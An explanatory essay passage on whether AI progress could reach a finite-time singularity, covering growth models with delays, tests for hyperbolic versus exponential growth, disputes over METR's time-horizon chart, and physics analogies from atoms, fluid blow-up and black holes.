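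*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed economic model that also has a singularity. In the model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, the singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields.

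### What a delay does

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) starts from Chan and colleagues' equation and replaces smooth progress with separate ideas. Ideas arrive at random, more often as A grows, and each one multiplies A by the same factor. If the returns ratio is above 1, A is certain to reach infinity in finite time, and otherwise it never does. This agrees with Ord's theorem, since with a ratio above 1 the average wait shrinks by a constant factor from one idea to the next, so the waits add up to a finite time.

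Without randomness, their example blows up after 16.65 months. (This is earlier than month 19 because they read the 4.5 months as the doubling time at the starting pace, and the pace picks up before the first doubling is complete.) With randomness, the date depends on how large the ideas are:

| Each idea multiplies A by | Average blow-up date (months) | 90% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
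| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

The forecast's uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the time remaining. When a tenth of the expected time is left, the range is a tenth as wide as it was originally.

All of this assumes that an idea helps to find the next one as soon as it arrives. Li and colleagues therefore also study a version in which it takes a time D to put an improvement to use:

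dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1-β) · (kA(t - D))^λ

The difficulty of finding ideas depends on the best software today, but the researchers run on software from D months ago. With this delay, A provably stays finite on every date, for any D above zero and any returns ratio.

The proof replaces A with B = A^β, which cancels the terms for today's difficulty and leaves dB/dt = C · B(t - D)^(λ/β), where C is a constant. If the delay D is three months, the rate of change of B over the next three months depends only on B's values over the past three, which are known and finite, so B grows by a finite amount. The same argument applies to each following three months, and any date is finitely many such periods away, so B is finite at every date.

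Growth in this model is still enormous in the long run. If the ratio is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by that ratio in every period of length D. With a ratio of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so A goes from a million to a trillion in about 6.4 months and to 10^24 in another 6.4.

A delay also changes the first year and a half, which matters more for planning. Li and colleagues assume in their example that A stayed at 1 for the three months before the start. On the day when A becomes infinite without a delay, it has grown only about tenfold with one, and its growth rate is a fifth higher than at the start. If A had been growing steadily beforehand, it would have grown nearly fiftyfold by that day, with a growth rate 2.3 times the original. Either way, the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate for month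 17 has not happened by then.

Li and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover a system in which some improvements are delayed and others take effect at once, which leaves room to argue for a singularity. In the last three months before any date, the delayed part of the feedback is finite, so the immediate part would have to produce the singularity by itself, with its own returns above 1. Chan and colleagues argue that software feeds back quickly because a company can use a better system for research almost immediately, whereas new hardware takes years. But they also note that training the largest models can take three months or more. Companies can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

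Ord points out that a singularity also becomes possible again if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) reaches a less absolute conclusion by considering how many researchers can usefully work at once. Engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. The tools available at any given time therefore limit the rate of progress, but better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, raise that limit.

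The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If it rises more slowly than their number but still faster than technology itself, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase forever. Trammell allows for a singularity, while Li and colleagues rule one out, because his ceiling rises as technology improves and their delay is fixed. He says that hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, and suggests giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

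### Fast growth without a singularity

Growth can transform society without becoming infinite, so I think the danger from AI depends little on whether a singularity is possible. Ord, who did the most to show how hard a singularity is to reach, makes the same point. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Li and colleagues give an example in which an ever larger share of AI labour moves from improving AI to overseeing it. This prevents a singularity, and AI grows exponentially instead, but oversight still falls further behind.

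The reply is weaker as a claim about society as a whole, because fast growth in AI need not mean fast growth in everything else. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that becomes infinitely productive at some tasks but can do little about others. If machines eliminate nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes an hour. They note that computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War without speeding up economic growth, and that physical law limits how efficient a power plant can be. Better researchers may also find fewer ideas than they hope for. The economists compare researchers to fishermen, and say AI could solve a problem with the fishermen but would not change "what is in the pond". A superintelligence might get around some of these limits by inventing new physical technology, and their model includes that possibility.

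Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Before it starts, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Finally, AI nears some upper limit and growth levels off.

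For example, suppose that each step doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later step takes 10% less time than the one before. If there is no limit to how short a step can be, A becomes infinite at the end of year 10. Now suppose that no step can take less than a month. A grows exactly as before for a little over nine years, doubling 24 times, and from then on it doubles every month. At the end of year 10 it is about 8.6 billion times its starting value.

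The second exponential phase depends on each step multiplying A by the same factor. If that factor kept increasing, growth would keep accelerating after the generation time reached its minimum, but still without a singularity. If each step added only a fixed amount, A would eventually grow linearly.

The plateau could also be far below the limits of physics. The best possible silicon chip may compute far less than matter can, and the best possible neural network may perform far worse than the best possible program for that chip. Ord writes that an AI might also stop improving much earlier because nobody has recorded the information it would need to learn certain skills.

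## How would growth towards a singularity look different from exponential growth?

A quantity heading for a singularity eventually grows faster and faster relative to its own size, while an exponential keeps the same relative growth rate forever. The two are easy to tell apart near the date of the singularity. Long before then, the difference is often smaller than the errors in the data, and some kinds of growth without a singularity speed up in much the same way.

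### What to look for on a chart

On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, while growth towards a singularity eventually bends upwards. The same difference appears in doubling times, which stay constant in exponential growth but shrink towards zero as growth approaches a singularity.

For the simplest hyperbola, with r = 2, a neater test is to plot 1/x against time. If x = 1/(1 - t/50), then 1/x = 1 - t/50, which falls in a straight line from 1 to zero in year 50. Extending the line to zero therefore gives the blow-up date. For other powers, 1/x is curved, but the reciprocal of the relative growth rate is a straight line for every r above 1. Under dx/dt = kx^r, the relative growth rate is 1/((r - 1)(t* - t)), so its reciprocal is (r - 1)(t* - t), which reaches zero at the blow-up date t*.

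The table gives the growth rates, in percent a year, of an exponential, a double exponential and a hyperbola that all start at 1 and grow by 2% a year at first.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 2 | 5.3 | 100 |

An upward bend on the logarithmic chart shows only that the growth rate has risen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of an AI system whose measured intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under many economic models, this would count as hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month, the quantity grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It grows about 1,300-fold in a year and by a factor of about 10^313 in ten years. The doubling times shrink towards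 zero, but there is no singularity. The straight-line test can distinguish the two patterns here, because one divided by the growth rate goes 10, 5, 3.3, whereas for a hyperbola that began with 10 and 5 it would reach zero in month three.

An economy's growth rate can rise even if each sector grows at a constant rate. Suppose that 99% of an economy grows by 1% a year and the other 1% grows by 5%. Total growth starts at 1.04% a year, reaches 3% after about 115 years and approaches 5% as the fast sector comes to dominate the economy. On a logarithmic chart, total output curves upwards for more than a century.

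Growth towards a singularity can also look slower than exponential at first. If dx/dt = e^x and x starts at 0.1, x becomes infinite at time 0.90. Its relative growth rate falls by three quarters before it rises again, so its curve on a logarithmic chart bends downwards for the first 59% of that time. Someone who saw only that part of the curve would expect a plateau.

A chart of 1/x can make exponential growth look like growth towards a singularity. If x starts at 1 and grows exponentially at 2% a year, 1/x is e^(-0.02t), which also falls towards zero and is nearly straight at first. A straight line drawn along the curve at any moment reaches zero 50 years later, so an analyst who drew a new line every year would always predict a singularity 50 years away. The chart can also make growth that has levelled off look as if it reached a singularity. If a quantity follows a hyperbola and then levels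 off at a thousand times its starting value, 1/x stops at a thousandth of its starting value, which looks like zero on most charts.

### Why early data cannot decide

The gap between a hyperbola and an exponential is tiny at first. In the 2% example, the hyperbola is about 2% above the exponential after ten years and about 12% above it after twenty. Early on, the logarithms of the two curves differ by roughly half the square of the fraction of the time to the singularity that has passed.

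Those figures make the test look easier than it is, because they are calculated from a known starting size and growth rate. An analyst normally chooses both to fit the data. An exponential that starts 1.6% lower and grows at a continuous rate of 2.55% a year stays within 1.6% of the hyperbola for all twenty years. Over forty years, when the hyperbola has grown fivefold and is only ten years from its singularity, the best-fitting exponential still stays within about 16% of it. For comparison, von Foerster and his colleagues accepted a scatter of 7% in their population figures.

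Looking at growth rates directly doesn't help much. A growth rate comes from the difference between two measurements, so it contains the errors of both. If each measurement is off by about 1%, a growth rate of 2% calculated from two successive years is typically off by 1.4 percentage points.

It is even harder to tell a hyperbola from a double exponential. In the 2% example, they differ by 0.2% after ten years and by 2% after twenty, though only the hyperbola ever becomes infinite. Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, because weak feedback can later become strong, or the reverse. He would still count feedback stronger than an exponential's as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how that strength is changing, and how far and how fast the generation time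 can fall. He therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Nine doublings

Li and colleagues use a model of AI research to calculate how much data would be enough if the form of the law were known. In their model, ideas arrive at random and each multiplies capability by the same factor. They make the task easy for the observer, who sees each idea as it arrives, knows how fast ideas came at the start, and only has to decide whether ideas keep arriving at that rate or speed up from the beginning by a known amount. The observer decides once, after a number of ideas fixed in advance, and may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case.

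| Each idea multiplies capability by | Ideas needed | Average time of decision (months) | Average time left (months) | Share of initially expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas to tell the two kinds of growth apart. By then capability has grown 512-fold, research is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and about 9% of the initially expected 19 months remains. If each idea raises capability by only 1%, the observer can tell which kind of growth it is before capability has grown fourfold.

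A single waiting time is weak evidence. In this model the random variation in a wait is as large as its average, so one short wait may be luck. Later waits are more informative because the predictions of exponential growth and growth towards a singularity differ more over time, and the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas. The two can therefore be told apart sooner when growth comes from many small ideas than when it comes from a few large ones.

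Real observers would do worse. Calculations by Li and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. In the doubling-sized case, that would mean about 14 ideas, with only 2% of the time left. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect. An observer who checked after every idea would also raise false alarms more often than the 5% the test allows. Finally, the test assumes that speeding up means a singularity, when the growth might instead be a double exponential.

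A real observer could do better in one respect, by looking at evidence besides the dates of ideas, such as how much of the research AI does.

Suppose the observer knows that a singularity will happen but is unsure how strong the feedback is. Li and colleagues take one of the published ranges for the returns ratio, about 0.7 to 2.1, and look only at values above 1. The median wait is then 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because ratios barely above 1 put the date so far away.

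### METR's time horizon

People look for such a bend most often in a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the chart's measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a human expert. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

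METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task about six times and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the AI's speed, and an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

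Early in 2026 the doubling times seemed to be shrinking. The horizons and release dates below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
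| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

These doubling times are too uncertain to give a blow-up date. A straight line through the first and last of them reaches zero in June 2027, but METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. At 5 hours, the last doubling time would be about 8 months, longer than the first, and the line would never reach zero. At 66 hours, it would be 1.3 months, and the line would have reached zero in spring 2026. Lee rightly says nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

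*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for the earlier chart and describes the trend as still exponential.

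The fall in doubling time from four months to 3.6 may be too small to show that doubling times are shrinking. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which is reassuring about the trend, but the fall from four months to 3.6 is also about 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number only shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down, but an error that grows with the length of the task could bend it. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people.

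Better evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a blog post, summarises an investigation of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If the underlying index measures proportional gains, a hyperbola fitted to both periods reaches infinity in about September 2027 for a twofold speed-up, September 2030 for a 1.3-fold one and February 2027 for a threefold one. But a single switch from one exponential to another twice as fast would fit the two periods equally well and never reach infinity.

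### Hyperbola, exponential or S-curve?

METR compared a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Soon after GPT-5 came out, a writer on an online forum reached the opposite conclusion by fitting

H = C/(t* - t)^q

where H is the horizon and C and q are constants. The blow-up date came out as November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. The squared error for q = 2 was about a sixth of the exponential's.

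Another forum member found the mistake. The first writer had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the errors in hours. Measured in hours, a 10% error on a two-hour task is larger than a tenfold overestimate of a one-minute task. Fitting to logarithms gives equal proportional errors equal weight, so it sacrifices accuracy on long tasks, which counted most in the comparison. When both curves were fitted in hours, the exponential had half the error of the hyperbola. The hyperbola also did badly in logarithms. The first writer checked the correction and accepted it.

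In the original results, the fit kept improving as q rose to about 40. The writer stopped at 3 only by assuming that infinity had to come within a few months of the first month-long task. Moravec's equations show that a hyperbola with a very high power is almost an exponential, so the data already suggested that a singularity was not near. The three dates have since passed, with the horizon at about a week.

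The critic then fitted a double exponential and an S-curve. Both looked about as good as the exponential, though the double exponential predicts much faster growth from now on and the S-curve much slower growth.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued for the S-curve. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, had passed on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This is the same unequal comparison as in the forum post, since they fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two errors are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either curve. They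 wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

Their particular curve was also fragile. An S-curve like theirs reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread of forum comments, gives METR's horizons around the time of the inflection point as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (released in April 2025) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (released that August). The ceiling was therefore between about three and four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, was above that ceiling.

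Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It treats capability as a product of separate technologies, such as the basic language model and the later training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that such a product can keep growing quickly until the last technology passes its inflection point. On this view, the straight line on METR's chart comes from a series of breakthroughs and will last only as long as new ones arrive. Their fit put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November update shows no slowdown, which could mean that the model is wrong or that another technology is now sustaining the growth.

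### Doublings that each take 10% less time

Some forecasters assume faster-than-exponential growth from the start. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, included in its 2025 forecast a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. As in the earlier example of steps that shrink by a tenth, the doubling times add up to ten times the first, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the first doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite in three years. It would grow hyperbolically, as 1/(t* - t)^6.6.

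The date depends heavily on the assumed 10% shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the wait is six years, and if each takes 20% less, it is 18 months. METR's data could hardly distinguish these rates. With 10% shrinkage, the first four doublings take 12.4 months instead of 14.4. By then the horizon is 16 times its starting value, compared with 11 times on a steady exponential. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, whose interval spanned a factor of 13.

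A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the 2025 version's accelerating curve put the horizon at 80% success at four hours by the end of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 managed only 27 minutes at 80%, though it then held the record at 50% success with 4 hours 49 minutes. The forecast was too high by a factor of nine. That is a large error for a dated forecast, but at METR's pace it amounts to a delay of about a year, and it is little evidence about whether doublings will get shorter later.

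In the model that the AI Futures Project published at the end of 2025, the horizon depends on effective compute instead of the calendar, and each doubling of the horizon can take less extra compute than the last. This can still produce a singularity, because if the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of compute, exponential growth in compute will reach that amount on a definite date. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that the group has called METR's chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin thinks the chart provides almost no basis for such extrapolation, because computers can score all its tasks automatically and few of them involve scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences.

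### An infinite time horizon

There is a good argument that the time horizon will eventually become infinite. If an AI can do any task people can do, however long it takes them, then there is no task length at which it starts to fail half the time. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon will have reached a singularity by then, and the doublings must have become shorter along the way.

Ord accepts that this could happen, but he thinks it would mean much less than it seems. He compares the time horizon with an engineer's measure of reliability, the mean time between failures. Suppose that a machine has a 10% chance of failing in any hour and that engineers reduce this by one percentage point a year. The mean time between failures is one divided by that chance. It starts at 10 hours, reaches 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This is an exact hyperbola with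 a blow-up date, yet the engineers have made the same modest improvement every year, and on the last day the machine simply stops failing. (Ord compares this to the coordinate singularities of physics.)

An infinite time horizon could likewise mean only that an AI never fails at the kinds of task METR tests. It might still be poor at original work, or at learning on the job or from few examples, and another AI might do the same tasks with far less computing power. METR's November update gives some reason to take this seriously. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

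The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks and success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length as METR assumes, the 50% horizon on this work rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, though estimating it requires extrapolating far beyond the measured success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing far more slowly than METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario would suggest.

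Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good scale for measuring AI capability. To say that AI is improving exponentially, one needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree means the same change in temperature. Every existing measure tracks something related to capability, but may not rise in proportion to it. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a bend in a chart, since a change of scale can straighten almost any rising curve. It matters less for population, which is measured by counting people.

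A singularity remains after some changes of scale that remove exponential growth, such as taking the logarithm. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord therefore thinks that someone looking for a singularity doesn't need to choose between a measure and its logarithm. But a singularity can disappear on a scale with a maximum. For example, when the time between failures becomes infinite, the percentage of hours without a failure is 100%.

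### Infinity on a Tuesday

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-joking blog post, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The author first looked for the single blow-up date that best fitted all five, but the best fit was always the latest date the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant blow-up date is practically a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well.

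The author then tested each measure separately and accepted a date only if the fit was best at a finite date and got worse at later ones. Only the count of papers passed, giving a date on a Tuesday in 2034, specified to the millisecond. When a reader pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, the author corrected them, but the date did not change because the exam scores had never affected it. The post concludes that machines are improving steadily while human excitement about them is heading for a singularity.

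That conclusion depends on the scales. The post takes the logarithm of the text a dollar buys before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential improvement. Exam scores cannot go above 100%, so they could never show a singularity. The Copilot series has only two data points, which any curve of this kind fits perfectly.

The count of papers is weak evidence too, because the post compares the hyperbola only with a straight line. Ordinary exponential growth would pass the same test. An exponential has no blow-up date, but fitting the post's formula to two or three doublings of one gives a best-fit blow-up date roughly three doubling times after the middle of the data.

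## What is a singularity in physics, and is a black hole a fair comparison?

In physics, a singularity is a place or moment where the equations of a theory give an infinite value or no value. Physicists usually take it as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. A black hole is a poor comparison for social change in most respects, but in both cases people can pass a point of no return without noticing.

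### When a theory divides by zero

In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, Hut (2017) states the physicists' attitude as a rule that when a prediction leads to division by zero, some new law or regularity will set in. Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, uses the atom as an example. Early in the twentieth century, physicists pictured electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the Sun. But a circling electric charge loses energy as radiation, so the electron should crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. If both are points, the distance between them falls to zero and the attraction becomes infinite.

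The mathematics is the same as in the growth models. In the classical theory, the electron moves inwards at a speed proportional to 1/d², where d is its distance from the nucleus. The quantity x = 1/d then obeys dx/dt = kx⁴, a power law with r = 4. For a hydrogen atom of normal size, x reaches infinity after about 16 trillionths of a second, and the electron takes seven eighths of that time to cover the first half of the distance.

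Atoms last longer than that, so nobody took the infinity for a fact about atoms. Over the next few decades physicists built quantum theory, in which a hydrogen atom has a lowest energy level, from which its electron cannot fall further.

Hut's rule gives the latest time at which the classical theory can fail, but not how much earlier it does. The classical equation ends in the same infinity wherever the electron starts, but its accuracy before then varies widely. It is wrong from the first moment for an electron in hydrogen's lowest energy level, which never starts to spiral inward. An electron that starts ten thousand times further out takes about 16 seconds to fall, and for nearly all of that time its average path in quantum theory is close to the classical spiral.

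In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests treating the blow-up date, when a growth model reaches infinity, as a time by which some effect missing from the model must have taken over. Ord doesn't think this discredits the models. If AI capability levels off only after growing by many orders of magnitude, a hyperbola might fit for a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities.

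Hut is harsher, and says predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics. He argues that people extrapolate too far from exponential trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The warning is fair, but it is unrelated to division by zero, because an exponential is finite on every date. The rule about infinities applies to hyperbolic models, and most people who build them already accept it.

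### Water at infinite speed

In 2026, mathematicians found a new example of a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, so every drop, however small, consists of smaller drops. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. Viscosity, the friction inside a fluid, evens out differences in speed. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier-Stokes singularity.

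OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof on 8 September that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce a singularity. An AI system found the proof, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The fluid starts at rest and is stirred by a smooth force. Within a finite time, its speed grows without bound in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand.

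Neither the force nor the energy becomes infinite. If a whirl halves in size in every direction while its speed doubles, for example, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy of motion halves. Keeping the force finite was harder, because the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction in the equations all become enormous near the blow-up and have to cancel so exactly that a smooth force makes up the difference.

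The proof builds on a method by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) explains for a simpler fluid in two dimensions. A force creates a patch of swirling fluid, and a larger existing patch makes it grow. The force then adds a much smaller patch, which grows in turn, and so on without end. Each patch develops so quickly that the previous one hardly changes. The times the patches take to develop add up to a finite total, so infinitely many appear before a fixed date. Ord's theorem on feedback loops also requires such times to have a finite total. In this two-dimensional fluid, the speed can stay finite while the vorticity, or local rate of spin, goes to infinity.

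The force leaves some doubt about what causes the blow-up, much as a hyperbola can come from a date built into the equation instead of from feedback. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 20 November that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had since used AI to prove a blow-up with no outside force, again with a version in Lean. They computed a flow that comes close to repeating itself on ever smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies near it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had yet to release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step. If each copy in such a flow is half as wide as the last, it moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...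 is 4/3, the infinitely many copies take a third longer than the largest one alone.

Real water would stop following the equations in the prize problem long before a singularity formed. Pressure drops in the middle of a fast whirl, and at around ten metres a second water near the surface can start to boil there, as it does behind a ship's propeller. Near the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres a second in water, the fluid compresses noticeably, which those equations don't allow. Water also consists of molecules about 0.3 nanometres apart. If a cascade begins with a whirl one centimetre across and each new whirl is a tenth as wide as the last, the ninth would be smaller than a molecule. OpenAI notes that at that scale one would have to follow the particles individually.

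Johansen and Sornette relied on friction and finite size to smooth out singularities in nature. But friction is not enough to prevent them in the Navier-Stokes equations. A real fluid cannot reach infinite speed because of physics that the equations leave out, such as the finite size of molecules. Li and colleagues point out that a fluid singularity is of a different kind from the one in their model of AI research, which limits the lesson for growth models. The fluid's speed becomes infinite in a shrinking region while its total energy stays finite, whereas in the growth model the total itself becomes infinite.

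### The horizon of a black hole

Two different infinities appear in the equations of a black hole, and only one of them is a reason to look for new physics.

A black hole forms when enough matter collapses into a small enough space. Around it lies the event horizon, the boundary from inside which no signal can reach a distant observer. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a black hole that doesn't rotate has a horizon of radius

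r_s = 2GM/c²

where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. That comes to about three kilometres for each mass of the Sun.

In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a formula for the gravity around such a mass. It contains the factor 1/(1 - r_s/r), where r is the distance from the centre. At the horizon r equals r_s, so the factor becomes infinite. By Hut's rule, new physics should begin there. But in 1933 Georges Lemaître pointed out that the infinity disappears in other coordinates. Physicists call an infinity that depends on the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity.

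Maps of the Earth have a coordinate singularity at the North Pole. It comes from the way longitude is defined, and the ice there is ordinary. Someone who walks in a circle one kilometre from the pole crosses about 57 degrees of longitude per kilometre walked. One metre from the pole, they cross about 57,000 degrees per kilometre, and the rate grows without limit as the circle shrinks.

The distant observer's time coordinate fails at the horizon. Suppose someone is falling into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has a mass of about 4.3 million Suns, and has one second left before crossing the horizon. While the time left on the falling person's watch drops from one second to a tenth, about 98 seconds pass in the distant observer's time. Each further tenfold drop takes another 98 seconds, without end. If t is the reading on the watch and t* is the reading at the crossing,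 the distant observer's time goes to infinity like -ln(t* - t). This is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense, but nothing happens to the person at t*. The distant observer never sees the crossing, only an image that slows down, reddens and fades.

What the falling person feels depends on the size of the black hole, because gravity pulls harder on the feet than on the head. These are the figures for somebody two metres tall who falls in feet first from far away:

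| Mass in Suns | Radius of horizon | Stretching at the horizon, in multiples of Earth's gravity | Time from horizon to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 km | 21 million | 0.00007 seconds |
| 4.3 million (Milky Way) | 13 million km | 0.0001 | 28 seconds |
| 6.5 billion (galaxy M87) | 19 billion km | 0.00000000005 | 12 hours |

The smallest of these would tear a person apart well outside its horizon. According to general relativity, a person crossing the horizon of either of the other two would notice nothing special. In 2012 four physicists argued that quantum effects might put a "firewall" of energetic particles at the horizon, and the question is still open.

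### What Penrose proved about the centre

Inside the horizon, every path leads towards the centre, even that of light. A rocket can't escape by firing its engines, since moving outwards there would be like moving into the past. In Schwarzschild's solution, the curvature of space and time becomes infinite at the centre. No change of coordinates removes this, because some measures of curvature have the same value in every coordinate system.

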